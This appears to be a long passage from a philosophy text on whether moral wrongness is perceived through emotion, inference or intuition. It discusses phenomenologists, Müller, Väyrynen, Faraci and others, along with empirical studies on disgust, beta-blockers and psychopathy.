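Some philosophers, starting with a group in Germany in the 1910s, think we register value before we respond to it with emotion. Anna, the bystander who sees the burning cat, seems to learn through her horror that the burning is wrong. On their view, she feels horror *at* the wrongness, so she must already have registered it in some other way. If they are right, the presentation version of the emotion-only claim is false even of emotional observers, and refuting it doesn't require finding a real Clara or David.

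### Feeling a value and responding to it

The German verb *wahrnehmen* means "to perceive", but its parts suggest taking something as true. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, used a matching verb, *wertnehmen*, for taking something as valuable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Phenomenology*, translators use "value-reception" for Husserl's term and "value-ception" for Max Scheler's. Both translations make the experience sound passive, whereas "taking" allows what a person already believes and cares about to influence it.

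Husserl and Scheler agreed that a being without feelings could not grasp values, but they disagreed about whether we grasp them through emotions. On Husserl's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, your outrage when someone mistreats a child *is* your seeing the treatment as brutal. Scheler held that you grasp the brutality in a feeling directed at the value itself, which phenomenologists call *Wertfühlen* or value-feeling, and then respond to that brutality with outrage.

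In 1916 Husserl's student Dietrich von Hildebrand gave this example of the mistreated child. He called his outrage a response to the vulgarity and brutality of the behaviour, qualities "with which I am already familiar". This could mean only that he already knew what brutality is, and he could still have recognised this instance of it through his outrage. The argument works only if he had grasped that *this* behaviour was brutal before he felt outraged. Scheler's theory makes the difference easy to miss, because Scheler thought we can grasp values, and their ranking from the agreeable up to the holy, before we experience any particular thing as having them.

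Müller (2019), in *Dietrich von Hildebrand*, explains that von Hildebrand based the stronger claim on a distinction between apprehending something and taking a position on it. When you see a scene, you take in what is there. When you feel joy about it, you direct something of your own towards it, and the joy can fill you in a way that a perception can't. You also feel joy in light of something, such as a friend's recovery, but it makes no sense to say that you see a tree in light of something. Nobody can take a position on something they are unaware of, so if indignation is a position on an injustice, you must be aware of the injustice first.

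### What Sam must register

Jean Moritz Müller has turned this into a more explicit argument. The main example in *How (Not) to Think of Emotions as Evaluative Attitudes* (Müller 2017) is Sam's anger at a remark of Sally's. Suppose Sally says in a meeting, in front of Sam, that nobody expects much of him, and Sam feels indignant. He must have heard the remark and understood it, which means knowing that it was about his work and that his colleagues were listening. Everyone in the debate accepts this much. Müller thinks Sam must also have registered that the remark was offensive.

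The evidence for this view comes mostly from what we can intelligibly say about people's emotions. If someone says that Sam is angry about Sally's remark, but not because it seems even remotely offensive to him, it is hard to understand what they are attributing to Sam. He may be angry because he drank too much, but that would only be a cause of his anger, not something he is angry in light of. People often explain their anger without mentioning offence, for example by saying that a remark touched on private matters. Müller replies that this explains Sam's anger only if touching on private matters made the remark seem offensive to him.

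The argument then runs as follows:

1. Sam's anger is a response to the remark's seeming offensive to him.
2. What he responds to must come before his response, so the remark seemed offensive before he was angry.
3. If this seeming was a genuine awareness of the offence, Sam had already apprehended the offence, and his anger came too late to do so.
4. If it was not genuine, the anger can do no better, because it rests on the seeming.

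The fourth step covers mistakes and lucky guesses. Sally might have insulted Sam, but he misheard her and took offence at something she never said. His anger would fit the situation only by accident. Müller concludes that emotions are ways of *acknowledging* values we are already aware of, and that they never reveal values.

Müller has since used this point to argue that the perceptual theory is incoherent. As *Who Needs Values When We Have Valuing?* (de Sousa, 2022) summarises the argument, the theory requires an emotion to apprehend something and respond to it at the same time. De Sousa doubts that the argument succeeds.

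There is also reason to doubt the first step. If someone says that Sam is angry, but not because the remark seems even remotely offensive to him, we naturally take them to mean that it doesn't seem offensive to him at all. Husserl could explain why it sounds wrong to say that Sam is angry at a remark that doesn't seem offensive to him. If being angry at a remark is a way for it to seem offensive, Sam can't be angry at it without its seeming so. Müller rejects this reading because the word "because" suggests that the remark's seeming offensive is Sam's reason for being angry. But when Sam says "I'm angry because it was offensive", he cites the remark's offensiveness, not an earlier experience of it, and he may be reporting what his anger revealed to him.

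The third step also needs more argument. Müller says that nobody can apprehend what they have already apprehended, but you can see that a blade is sharp and then feel that it is. You learn nothing new by touching it, but you still perceive its sharpness. Emotion might likewise be a second way of apprehending value. This would not rescue the presentation version, but it would leave the appreciation version unaffected.

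Many people will also object that they notice nothing between hearing an insult and getting angry. Müller answers that you can be aware of something without noticing it. You can look in a drawer for your wallet, fail to spot it, and later realise you saw it there. In *Mansfield Park*, Miss Crawford is drawn to Edmund by a charm in his sincerity that she can feel but could not explain to herself. These are good examples of unnoticed awareness, but the more Müller relies on such awareness, the harder it becomes to tell Sam's unnoticed awareness of the *offence* from his awareness of what Sally said and who was listening.

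### Is the prior awareness a feeling?

Kevin Mulligan (2009), in *On Being Struck By Value*, tries to describe this awareness through the example of a man who is struck by the brutality of Maria's treatment of Hans. Being struck in this way is a kind of knowledge, since nobody can be struck by brutality that isn't there. It is also affective, but it has no valence, meaning that it is neither positive nor negative, so on most accounts it isn't an emotion. The man will probably go on to dislike Maria, but another man might be struck by the same brutality and admire her for it. Mulligan compares the state to surprise, which is affective but in itself neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

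Mulligan points to exclamations as evidence that such a state exists. "How sad I am!" expresses an emotion, but Mulligan thinks "How vulgar!" expresses that the speaker is struck by vulgarity, and no emotion apart from occasional surprise. This evidence is suggestive at best. People who exclaim "How vulgar!" often sound disgusted, and a defender of the emotion-only claim will say that they are expressing mild disgust.

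Mulligan rejects the idea that our basic awareness of value could involve no feeling. We have no sense organs for value, and such an awareness would not explain why grasping a value draws us towards some actions and away from others. Our capacity for feeling is limited, so devotion to one value, such as justice, can blind people to the rest. This would be puzzling if the awareness involved no feeling, since learning to see red does not stop anyone from seeing green.

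The argument from prior awareness therefore supports the non-emotional side less than it first appears to. If Scheler and Mulligan are right, Anna learned of the wrongness through a feeling, though not through her horror. Defenders of the presentation version could then claim, as they could with felt unfittingness, that only *feeling* presents value, and both philosophers would support them.

Audi may gain more from this view, because he needs felt unfittingness to be a conscious sense of wrong that is neither an emotion nor a judgment, and value-feeling would be one. But Mulligan's example of the man who admires Maria is open to the same doubts as the example of the swindler who enjoys seeing a customer cheated. The admirer might have registered only how rough and violent Maria was, or his admiration might have hidden some discomfort.

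Von Hildebrand seems to have lost confidence in value-feeling. Mulligan regards von Hildebrand's early papers as the best defence of the idea, but reports that it disappears from his later work. There he divides its role between a non-affective perceptual grasp of value and the affective experience of being moved by value, which he does not count as knowledge. Mulligan agrees that being moved is not knowledge, because it has a valence and knowledge has none. Pain makes this argument doubtful, since it is unpleasant and is also how you find out that your hand is on a hot stove.

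Müller leaves open whether the prior awareness is value-feeling or something else. It could instead be seeing a thing in light of what you care about. Sam, for example, hears Sally's remark as a slight because he cares about his standing with his colleagues. He need not be feeling anything when she starts to speak, but a person who cared about nothing could not hear the remark as a slight. This account is close to Murdoch's view of love.

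Stéphane Lemaire doubts that emotions present value at all. When you see a red ball, your experience presents a round shape and a red colour. In *Sur la phénoménologie évaluative et le caractère approprié des émotions*, Lemaire (2018) asks how fear could present danger in a similar way. When you fear a lion, much of what you feel is the state of your own body, and that feeling does not seem to present anything about the lion. Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni have suggested that danger belongs to the attitude of fear rather than to what fear presents. Just as believing something is taking it to be true, fearing something would be taking it to be dangerous. In *Are Emotions Evaluative Modes?*, Jérôme Dokic and Lemaire argue that there are only two ways to develop this suggestion and that neither can work.

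Lemaire then considers whether an unconscious appraisal of the lion could change how it looks, so that you would literally see it as dangerous. This perception would be totally cold, with no bodily response, facial expression or motivation, so it could not be the fear, although it might cause it. Defenders of learned, unemotional moral perception are hoping for just this kind of perception. But Lemaire only calls the hypothesis interesting, and notes that it would not cover emotions that rest on thoughts, such as the fear that a nearby nuclear plant is polluting your water. Showing that emotions do not present value is also only half of what the phenomenologists wanted, because perhaps nothing presents it and we just judge that some things are dangerous or unjust.

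### Emotions that rest on non-moral facts

Defenders of emotion can accept that every emotion rests on some earlier awareness but deny that this awareness must be of *value*. Jonathan Mitchell, whom Hutton lists among the philosophers who ground moral experience in emotion, denies that awareness of value must come first, as does Robert Cowan. Milona and Naar work out this reply in detail in *Sentimental Perceptualism and the Challenge from Cognitive Bases*.

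An emotion's cognitive base is the set of mental states to which it responds. You cannot fear a bear unless you see it, remember it or believe that it is there. Sight does not depend on a prior state in this way, and critics of the perceptual theory think this difference refutes it. Milona and Naar reply that the difference does not matter. You need to be aware of the bear before you fear it, but you don't need to have thought about your reasons for avoiding it. Likewise, Sam needs to hear and understand Sally's remark before he gets angry at it, but his anger can be what first presents the remark as offensive.

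Their position depends on this point. Robert Roberts has compared emotions to perceptions that depend on concepts, as when you see a camouflaged rabbit because someone told you it was there. Milona and Naar warn their allies against the comparison. If Sam needs a prior evaluative state to be angry, and that state is already justified or can justify beliefs, then that state, not his anger, is the source of his moral knowledge. If the state is neither justified nor able to justify beliefs, it is unclear how the resulting anger could justify anything. Both sides therefore agree that if Müller is right about what Sam must register, emotion is not the foundation of moral knowledge.

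Ralph Wedgwood raised a separate problem for a non-evaluative base. Suppose a mother arrives early at school and sees other children mocking and pushing her son. What she sees and believes, together with her disposition to get angry at such things, seem to explain her anger completely, with no role for the wrongness of the bullying. By contrast, the redness of a tomato does help to explain why you see red.

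Milona and Naar reply that we could dismiss the objects of sight by the same reasoning. The round mouth of a jar casts different patterns on your eye from different angles, and your visual system follows principles that turn all of them into an experience of something round. You could explain the experience by the pattern and the principles alone, but that would leave out the fact that the pattern was there only because the jar is round. Similarly, the mother would have been just as angry if the children had taunted her son for being tall. Her anger depends on her seeing one of a range of things, and she might have seen none of them if there had been no reason to help him.

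This is a good answer to Wedgwood if the range is the right one. A mother who gets just as angry when her son loses a fair race also has a disposition. Crow asks about perception why we should expect our principles to be the true ones, and the same question applies to emotion.

Cowan disagrees with Milona and Naar about whether an emotion that rests on a belief can directly justify an evaluative belief. Suppose Sam missed a meeting and a colleague tells him what Sally said there. According to Milona and Naar, Cowan holds that Sam's anger can still directly justify his belief that the remark was offensive, as long as his belief about what she said is justified and does not already have the same content as the anger. Milona and Naar think that anger based on testimony typically cannot do this. They draw on Kendall Walton's argument that we see real things through photographs but not through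 drawings, because a drawing depends on what the artist believed. Memory is like a photograph, so Sam's anger could directly justify his belief if he remembered the remark. Testimony is more like a drawing, so he would have to infer that the remark was offensive from his anger together with what his colleague told him. This result is surprising, since he might feel exactly the same anger in both cases, but it preserves the similarity between emotion and perception.

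The disagreement with Müller is harder to settle, because both views fit ordinary experience. You can leave a meeting irritated and realise only an hour later that a colleague had patronised you. Müller will say that you were aware of the insult all along without noticing that you were. Milona and Naar can say that you were aware only of the words and the tone, and that your irritation was your first sign of the insult.

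But Sam's anger might also come late. He hears the remark, recognises at once that it is an insult, and gets angry only on the walk home. Or he never gets angry, because he has known Sally for years. Müller's view requires awareness of value to come before *every* emotion. But a single case like this would refute the presentation version, provided Sam perceived the offence during the meeting and did not just infer it from what he knows about insults.

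## The view that moral "seeing" is fast inference or intuition

Sam could recognise an insult instantly and calmly without perceiving that it was offensive. On Väyrynen's account of moral experience, he perceived only the remark and inferred the insult from it by habit. If so, he is not a counterexample to the presentation version, which concerns only what we grasp without inference.

Väyrynen argues that when the burning cat strikes you as wrong, the wrongness need not belong to the perceptual part of your experience. He holds this while granting that we may perceive high-level properties, that beliefs and moods may shape what we perceive, and that the flames, the wrongness and your revulsion may seem like one seamless experience.

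Väyrynen thinks moral "seeing" comes from an implicit, habitual transition in thought. Suppose you see hoodlums set fire to a cat. The sight engages your belief that it is normally wrong to cause needless suffering, and you come to represent the act as wrong. That belief has also helped shape what you tend to feel, so you feel revulsion as you make the judgement, and the act simply strikes you as wrong. You may be unable to state the belief, or you may have no principle in mind and just recognise a pattern you couldn't describe.

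The model for this view is a physicist called Marie, who looks into a cloud chamber and "sees" that a proton has gone by. Her state is as reliably linked to protons as Norma's is to badness, but it doesn't follow that her visual experience represents protons, because she may be exercising trained scientific judgment.

Marie's case also suggests that practice could make a moral verdict immediate even for someone who has no emotion about the act. In Väyrynen's version of the contrast between Norma and Pathos, the man without empathy does represent the burning as bad, but he has to figure it out. Marie reaches her verdict without working it out, and all she needs to feel is conviction.

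### Fine Wine

Väyrynen's other main example is a real-life case involving a wine maker, Greg, and a connoisseur, Michael. Greg tastes a wine's non-evaluative qualities and classifies it as fine or not on that basis. Michael says he can also taste the fineness. Their experiences may well differ, since Michael's satisfaction may come sooner and blend more completely with the flavours. But Greg has no less training or knowledge, and presumably both men can pick out the same wines. Greg's verdict is sometimes quicker than usual, and Michael's is sometimes slower. Väyrynen concludes that they differ mainly in how quickly and smoothly they get from the flavours to the verdict, and that we have no good reason to say Michael tastes a property that Greg misses.

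The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a moral version in which the two men watch a father hug his child. Greg, who rarely engages in moral theorising, classifies the hug as good because of the non-moral features he perceives. Michael, a world-class moral philosopher, claims to see its goodness. But a defender of perceptual learning could say that Michael's training, which Greg lacks, has changed what Michael sees.

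Two equally experienced teachers might watch some pupils throw a boy's bag around while he tries to laugh along. One notices the bag and the strained laugh and concludes that the pupils are wronging him. The other says she just saw that they were. Both are calm, and over the years they have noticed and missed the same incidents. On Väyrynen's account, the only difference between them is that the second teacher reaches the verdict faster.

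That account of her is reasonable, but it isn't the only one. A child sounding out letters and a fluent reader can identify the same words, but the page seems to look different to the fluent reader, who can hardly help seeing words on it. The second teacher may be like the fluent reader. The wine example shows that we can explain her report without supposing that she perceives wrongness, but it doesn't show that she fails to perceive it.

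### What would the premise be?

If the second teacher is making an inference, she needs premises, and Sarah McGrath has argued that ordinary observers don't have them. To deduce that the parent in the parking lot acted wrongly, you would have to know a non-moral condition that is sufficient for wrongness, know it as well as you know your conclusion, and base your conclusion on it. Hardly anyone could state such a condition.

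Wodak (2019), in *Moral perception, inference, and intuition*, replies that this would rule out too much. You know at once that "this sentence are ungrammatical" is ungrammatical, but you would probably struggle to state an accurate rule for subject-verb agreement. If you can apply a complex grammatical rule that you cannot state, you may be able to do the same with a moral rule.

The rule might also allow exceptions. If you know only that Tweety is a bird, you can reasonably conclude that Tweety flies, although penguins don't. "Hitting children is wrong" could support a conclusion in the same way. McGrath objects that a claim about *most* cases of hitting children would be statistical, and we could know it only by first observing that particular cases were wrong. Wodak answers that the rule is about what hitting children is like by nature, and that we could know it through moral reasoning,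 much as philosophers argue, without counting cases, about whether eating meat is wrong.

The comparison with grammar is helpful but not decisive. Linguists often say that we know by intuition which sentences are acceptable, so, as Wodak acknowledges, our knowledge of grammar might not be inferential either.

### Is the inferential account simpler?

Väyrynen argues that the inferential account is simpler than the view that we perceive moral properties, because it uses only inferences, habits and emotional dispositions, which everyone already accepts. It also covers more cases. A street child's poverty can strike you as bad when you see it, look at a photograph of it or hear it described, and a single capacity could explain all three reactions. A defender of moral perception needs a second capacity to explain at least some of them.

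Moral perception would also take more steps than perceiving a pine. To see a tree as a pine, you add one high-level property to its colours and shapes. You would have to add two to see the burning as wrong, first the cat's distress and then, to that distress, wrongness. Robert Cowan has suggested that both could be added in one step, but Väyrynen sees no principled reason to think this would always happen.

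These points count most against Väyrynen's main target, the view that moral beliefs penetrate perception. They count less against perceptual learning, which Väyrynen sets aside in a note as not particularly promising, but which we have reason to accept anyway. The variety of cases also doesn't rule out perception in some of them, just as it doesn't for recognizing pines, where Väyrynen leaves the question open.

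### Telling an inference from a perception

Since an inference can go unnoticed, we need some other way to detect one. One test is whether the appearance persists when it conflicts with what you believe. Perceptual illusions such as the Müller-Lyer usually do. Väyrynen adds the example of a drawing in which a black box hides the middle of what looks like one absurdly long horse. You may be sure that there are two ordinary horses behind the box, but you still see the long one. So if burning the cat still struck a utilitarian as wrong after she had convinced herself that it was for the best, her experience might seem perceptual.

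Väyrynen replies that emotions and habits of thought are stubborn too. Someone who decided long ago that there is nothing wrong with homosexuality may still feel disgust at seeing two men kissing, and both accounts can use that disgust to explain why the moral appearance persists. Väyrynen also doubts that moral appearances are as stubborn as illusions. Many people who turn against eating meat come to see a meat dinner differently, whereas no belief about the two horses makes the illusory long horse disappear.

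A more promising test is what we do when we doubt an appearance. You look more closely at a barn if you suspect that it is only a façade. But if you doubt your impression that an act is wrong, you are more likely to check it as you would a line of thought, by imagining the act from someone else's point of view or asking whether you have overlooked something relevant.

The contrast isn't perfectly sharp. You might look again at a hard handshake and see that both men are smiling, which corrects your view of what happened. But once you know exactly what happened, looking harder won't tell you whether it was wrong. Similarly, a forester who has seen everything there is to see of a tree may still wonder what kind it is and consult a book. So the test is good evidence that we don't perceive wrongness the way we perceive length, but weaker evidence that we don't perceive it the way we perceive that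 a tree is a pine.

### Faraci's principle

David Faraci argues in *A Hard Look at Moral Perception* that even if Väyrynen is mistaken and wrongness does appear in perceptual experience, moral knowledge would still have to start somewhere else. His argument rests on the principle that perceiving X through an experience of Y gives you knowledge of X only if you have background knowledge of how X and Y are related.

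In the example of Norm and Vera, a bus cuts off their car, and Vera scowls and shouts. If Vera had known the bus was coming and were only acting, Norm would still see her as angry. So unless he has direct access to her mind, he sees her anger through her behaviour, and the principle applies.

Nobody can remove an act's wrongness without changing something else about the act. But someone could convincingly fake the burning with a mechanical cat and holographic flames, and the scene would still look wrong to you. Faraci concludes that we perceive wrongness through non-moral experiences. The principle then implies that you need background knowledge linking the burning of cats to wrongness.

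You might have learned by perception that burning cats is wrong, if you had seen several cats burned and seen each time that it was wrong. But to see that it was wrong, you would have needed to know another link, perhaps between suffering and wrongness, and to learn that link by perception, you would have needed a further one. At some point you must know a link that you did not learn by perception.

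The principle seems to cast doubt even on the perception of buses, since we see a bus through its shape and colour. Faraci suggests that an experience of those shapes and colours may *be* an experience of a bus, in which case we don't need background knowledge to get from one to the other. He doubts that this is true of wrongness. Someone can apparently take in all the non-moral features of a scene without its striking them as wrong, or as right.

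### Training without premises

Preston Werner's reply, *Moral Perception without (Prior) Moral Knowledge* (2018), argues that an experience can justify a moral belief without help from substantive moral knowledge that we have independently of experience. It calls this pure moral perception. Werner can tell a piano from an acoustic guitar by ear, but has no beliefs about which qualities of tone distinguish them. The perceptual system holds the relevant information below the level of belief, as it does when we recognise chairs. It could hold information linking suffering to wrongness in the same way, even in someone who knows no moral principle.

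Faraci (2019), in *Moral Perception and the Reliability Challenge*, accepts that Werner may well be right about this, but argues that it does not make our moral knowledge any less puzzling. Imagine two onlookers from the same culture watching someone burn a cat. One has absorbed the belief that burning cats is wrong and infers that this act is wrong, while the other has absorbed a perceptual habit and simply sees that it is. If the culture is too unreliable a source to give the first onlooker knowledge, the second cannot have knowledge merely because the culture shaped their perception instead of their beliefs. This argument is close to Crow's complaint, and it seems right. But the reliability problem it raises applies equally to inference, intuition and emotion.

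Audi denies that background beliefs turn moral perception into inference. You may need certain beliefs to acquire moral concepts, and your beliefs may affect what you experience, but neither point implies that your verdict rests on those beliefs as premises. The fact that you *could* have inferred the verdict doesn't imply this either. Suppose you hear someone insult your friend in a way that only a person who knows the local conventions would recognise. You can hear that the speaker is wronging your friend, even though a newcomer with a phrasebook might infer it.

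Wodak makes the same point about sight. Even if the visual system works by unconscious inference, as Jerry Fodor thought, it doesn't follow that premises justify your belief that there is a cat on the mat.

Audi and Wodak are right that a background belief can help cause a moral verdict without being a premise for it. We can test whether it is a premise by asking whether the verdict would still be justified if the belief turned out not to be. Julia condemned a kiss because of a belief she had reached by bad reasoning, and her verdict seemed no better justified than that belief. Väyrynen expects this to be the usual case and compares moral perception to memory, which can pass on justification but cannot add any. The case is less clear for someone whose teachers had poor reasons for the beliefs that shaped her training, but who now recognises cruelty reliably and has forgotten the lessons.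 Her verdicts seem to be justified independently of those beliefs, as Audi's account predicts.

Kieran Setiya, as Wodak reports his view, does not require the kind of link Faraci demands. Setiya holds that if an act is bad because it is painful, whatever justifies you in believing that it is painful also justifies you in believing that it is bad, even if you don't know that the two are connected. McGrath objects with the case of a woman who watches a recording of nerve fibres firing in a child's brain and has no idea that this means pain. If evidence of the firing is evidence of pain, and evidence of pain is evidence of badness, then she has evidence that something bad is happening, which is hard to believe. Wodak thinks Setiya can resist this conclusion, because the way firing fibres produce pain may be a different relation from the way pain makes something bad, and the two relations may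 not form a single chain.

### Intuition

In arguing for moral perception, McGrath assumes that you know the parent acted wrongly either by perception or by inference. Wodak points out that you might know it by intuition instead. Michael Huemer and other intuitionists hold that something can seem true to the intellect much as it can seem a certain way to the senses, and that either kind of seeming gives you some justification for believing it. An intuition in this sense differs from an inference because it doesn't rest on premises, and from a perception because you can have one with your eyes shut.

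Chudnoff (2015), in *Moral Perception: High-Level Perception or Low-Level Intuition?*, lists four things we might describe as seeing: that something green is wriggling, that an iguana is in distress, that someone is wrongfully harming an iguana, and that torturing animals is wrong. The first two are perceptions, and the last is an intuition. The third is disputed. It concerns a particular event in front of you, like the second, but it also represents a moral property, like the fourth.

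Intuition, like emotion on Hutton's account, can explain our verdicts on imagined and witnessed wrongs in the same way. It can also explain how people judge imagined cases calmly, as they often do with trolley problems.

Cecchini (2022), in *Are moral intuitions intellectual perceptions?*, argues that we can explain moral intuition without positing a special quasi-perceptual state. Lyons uses "intuition" in a looser, everyday sense, which would cover much of what Väyrynen describes as habitual transition.

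### What is left of the emotion-only claim

If either account is right, a calm observer like Clara or David may know that the burning is wrong, but not by perceiving its wrongness. If they infer it, emotion could still be our only perception-like access to value, because inference isn't perception-like. If they instead have the kind of intuition Huemer describes, an unemotional state presents the wrongness to them without inference, and the presentation version is false. Its defenders could avoid this result by arguing, as Cecchini does, that intuitions are not like perceptions.

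Even if the claim is true, it matters much less than it seemed to. It was interesting mainly because it suggested that people who feel nothing are blind to wrongs, or at least have to work them out from rules. But if Väyrynen is right, practice may let them recognise a wrong as quickly as Marie recognises a proton. According to Lyons, beliefs about value that come from intuition have much the same standing as they would if we literally perceived value. A calm juror who intuits that a landlord has cheated his tenant would then be about as well placed as an indignant one.

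Emotion remains more important on the inferential account than on the intuitive one. If David infers a verdict from his moral beliefs, the verdict is only as well justified as those beliefs, and he or his teachers may have needed emotion to justify them.

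## Whether people ever perceive a wrong without feeling anything

The emotional and non-emotional sides first disagree about a factual question, whether people ever perceive a wrong without feeling any emotion. A single case would refute the presentation version of the emotion-only claim. Clara and David are imaginary, so defenders of non-emotional moral perception still need a real one.

Hutton, who defends the role of emotion, has not come across a compelling case in the literature of someone perceiving a wrong without feeling anything. Most writers discuss Harman's burning cat or something similar. Hutton constructs a case for the critics rather than leaving them to produce one.

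### Mr Jaded

Mr Jaded is a teacher who encounters a lot of rudeness and always notices it. He cannot state principles that cover all its forms, and if pressed he says he "knows rudeness when he sees it". Insolent pupils used to make him angry. After years in the classroom, he reports feeling nothing about them and calmly sends them to the headteacher.

Mr Jaded's case is a better test than Barney's, because Mr Jaded once had the ordinary reactions and has not missed any training that emotion provides. One weakness is that rudeness is a thick property, so perceiving it may only be perceiving a social fact. Hutton invites readers to substitute another moral property, and unfairness would work. Suppose Mr Jaded can tell at a glance when one pupil is letting another take the blame.

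Hutton offers two ways to explain the case away. The first is that Mr Jaded, like Ben, may have an emotion that he cannot detect by introspection. Hume's calm passions are a precedent for this idea, and experiments with masked images give it more striking support. Researchers show a picture for about 25 milliseconds and then cover it with a neutral one, so that participants are not aware of having seen it. A picture of a spider can still speed up their hearts, activate the amygdala, and make them frown and sweat. Many report no feeling, yet such reactions can affect how much they think a drink is worth. Mr Jaded may likewise recognise which pupils are being rude through irritation too faint for him to notice.

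These experiments show that people can react emotionally without knowing it, so Hutton has independent evidence for hidden emotions. But the participants did not know that they had seen a spider, whereas Mr Jaded sees the pupil plainly and still finds no feeling when someone asks him. The hidden reactions also changed people's opinion of something unrelated, which does not show that an unnoticed feeling could reliably enable a teacher to identify which of thirty pupils is being insolent.

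The other explanation is that Mr Jaded feels nothing but is making an inference he can't put into words. Stating abstract principles is a skill that philosophy students have to learn, so he may believe some principles about rudeness without being able to state them. Or he may reason by analogy, concluding that Sam is being rude because Sam's shrug resembles, in the respects that matter, one he judged rude ten years ago. Hutton suggests that in either case he is drawing on what he learned from his emotions in his angrier years.

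This explanation weakens Hutton's argument about Fred. If people often hold moral principles they can't state, it looks less uncharitable to suppose, as Sturgeon does, that Fred held anti-utilitarian principles all along.

### Whether anything could count against the claim

Each explanation is reasonable by itself, but a defender who can switch freely between them could make the presentation version impossible to refute. If instruments detect an emotional reaction in Mr Jaded, the defender can say that he was not unemotional after all. If they detect nothing, the defender can say that he was making an inference.

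Hutton suggests testing the first explanation by measuring whether Mr Jaded's body and brain react in ways that match anger or dislike. A positive result would not be conclusive, because the emotion might come after he recognises the rudeness, in which case it could not explain how he recognised it. Avramova and Inbar (2013), in *Emotion and moral judgment*, distinguish the claim that emotions follow from moral judgments from the claims that emotions strengthen or produce them. They find plenty of evidence that emotions accompany moral judgments, but very little that an emotion can make someone judge a morally neutral act to be wrong.

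The reaction must also be the right kind. Healthy people sweat a little more when they approve of killing one person to save several, and researchers have taken this as a sign of emotional conflict. Avramova and Inbar point out that these people may just be anxious about what others will think of their answer. Facial muscles are more informative. In one experiment they describe, unfair acts activated the muscles people use to express disgust, while harmful acts activated those for anger. The stronger the movement, the more severely people later judged the act.

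It is harder to test whether Mr Jaded is making an inference. One way is to discredit a premise. If he infers that Sam is being rude from another boy's shrug ten years ago, he should start to doubt it when he learns that the other boy had a tic. But he has probably seen thousands of shrugs, and nobody can discredit them all. A belief that rests on thousands of forgotten examples, and that its owner can't state, is also very hard to tell apart from a trained way of seeing. A defender who still insists that it must be inference is therefore saying little about how Mr Jaded's mind works.

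A more promising approach is to interfere with the emotion. If Mr Jaded relies on a faint irritation to notice which pupils are rude, dampening it should make him miss some of them. If he did miss some, that would be evidence that he relies on the irritation, even if no instrument could detect it directly.

### Adding a feeling and dampening one

Psychologists have more often tried to add an emotion. In dozens of experiments, they made participants feel disgust unrelated to the acts they were judging. Some participants sat at a dirty desk or smelled something foul. Others had been hypnotized to feel disgust when they read a particular word. In one of the hypnosis experiments, people judged a case of bribery to be wrong whether or not they felt disgusted, rating it about 91 out of 100 for wrongness when they did and about 79 when they did not.

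That difference is larger than experiments on disgust usually find. *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment* (May 2018) reports a meta-analysis by Justin Landy and Geoff Goodwin of 51 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. On average, disgust made moral judgments harsher by a very small amount, 0.11 of a standard deviation. The unpublished experiments showed no effect, which suggests that researchers have been more likely to publish positive results. The evidence since then is mixed. *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment*, by Gray, MacCormack and colleagues, mentions a large replication that found no effect and a later study that found one after accounting for how sensitive each participant was to disgust.

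These results make it less likely that stray feelings, like those in the masked-image experiments, could do much to shape a moral judgment. But Mr Jaded's irritation, if he has any, is *about* the pupil's behaviour. More importantly, disgust experiments test whether adding a feeling is enough to change a judgment. The presentation version implies that people never perceive wrongness without emotion, and making people more emotional can't test that.

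Gray and colleagues ran a more relevant experiment with propranolol, a beta-blocker that dampens the body's arousal. They randomly gave healthy young adults either the drug or a placebo, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which. The participants then rated how immoral, harmful and disgusting various acts were, from everyday ones such as lying to unusual ones such as having sex with a corpse. The drug did not directly change how immoral participants thought the acts were. It only changed how closely their moral judgments followed their ratings of disgustingness, and only for the unusual acts.

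If people recognized that lying is wrong by feeling their hearts pound, propranolol should have made lying seem less wrong. But Hutton takes no stand on what emotions are, and can reply that the drug calms the body without removing the emotion. That reply is plausible, since a person with a steady pulse can still be appalled. The participants also already believed that lying is wrong before the experiment, so they did not need to discover it through any feeling.

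### People who feel less

Hutton modelled Barney on people with psychopathy, who typically feel little empathy or guilt. If they judge wrongs as well as anyone else, emotion might seem unnecessary.

Early results suggested that people never perceive a wrong without feeling anything. In the standard task, participants say whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Levy (2014) explains in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three think talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but pulling hair is wrong even then. In a small study by James Blair, psychopathic inmates tended to say that every act they were asked about would be wrong even if someone in authority allowed it. They may have failed to see a difference between talking and hair-pulling, or wanted to show the researchers how seriously they took rules.

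Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove that incentive. They told 109 inmates that the community regarded only half of the acts as moral violations, and asked them to pick out which ones. An inmate's total psychopathy score did not predict his accuracy. But May notes that inmates with greater emotional deficits, one component of the total, were somewhat less accurate. So the study gives a little support to the view that emotion matters to moral perception, although its main result seems to go against it.

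*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) provides the largest body of evidence, a meta-analysis of 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for only about 2% of the variation in moral judgment between people. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones. Even this small difference may not be a defect. Most of the studies used dilemmas like the footbridge case, and the researchers counted willingness to sacrifice one person for several as the unusual answer, though utilitarians think it is the right one.

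People with psychopathic traits differed more clearly in what they cared about. In a smaller set of studies, where participants reported which considerations mattered to their moral judgments, Marshall and colleagues found a correlation of −0.26 between psychopathy and concern about harm. Similarly, in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) found that, among 102 students, those with more of these traits were more willing to say that they *would* sacrifice someone, but no more likely to call it acceptable.

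Research since the meta-analysis has mostly complicated this picture. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of offenders, found no meaningful link between total psychopathy scores and moral decisions, because different components of psychopathy predicted opposite decisions. In a study from *Beyond Trolleyology*, American online workers said either whether they found an act acceptable or whether society would find it acceptable. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ from others in both their own standards and their understanding of society's standards.

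The weak correlations do not show that people can perceive wrongs without emotion. Many of the participants were students or members of the public with somewhat raised scores, and they presumably feel a good deal. Marshall and colleagues suggest that those who feel very little may have learned the socially appropriate answers, and quote an old remark that psychopathic people "know the words, but not the music". Hutton can accept all of this, having already allowed that people like Barney can know from reasoning or from others that it is wrong to hurt animals.

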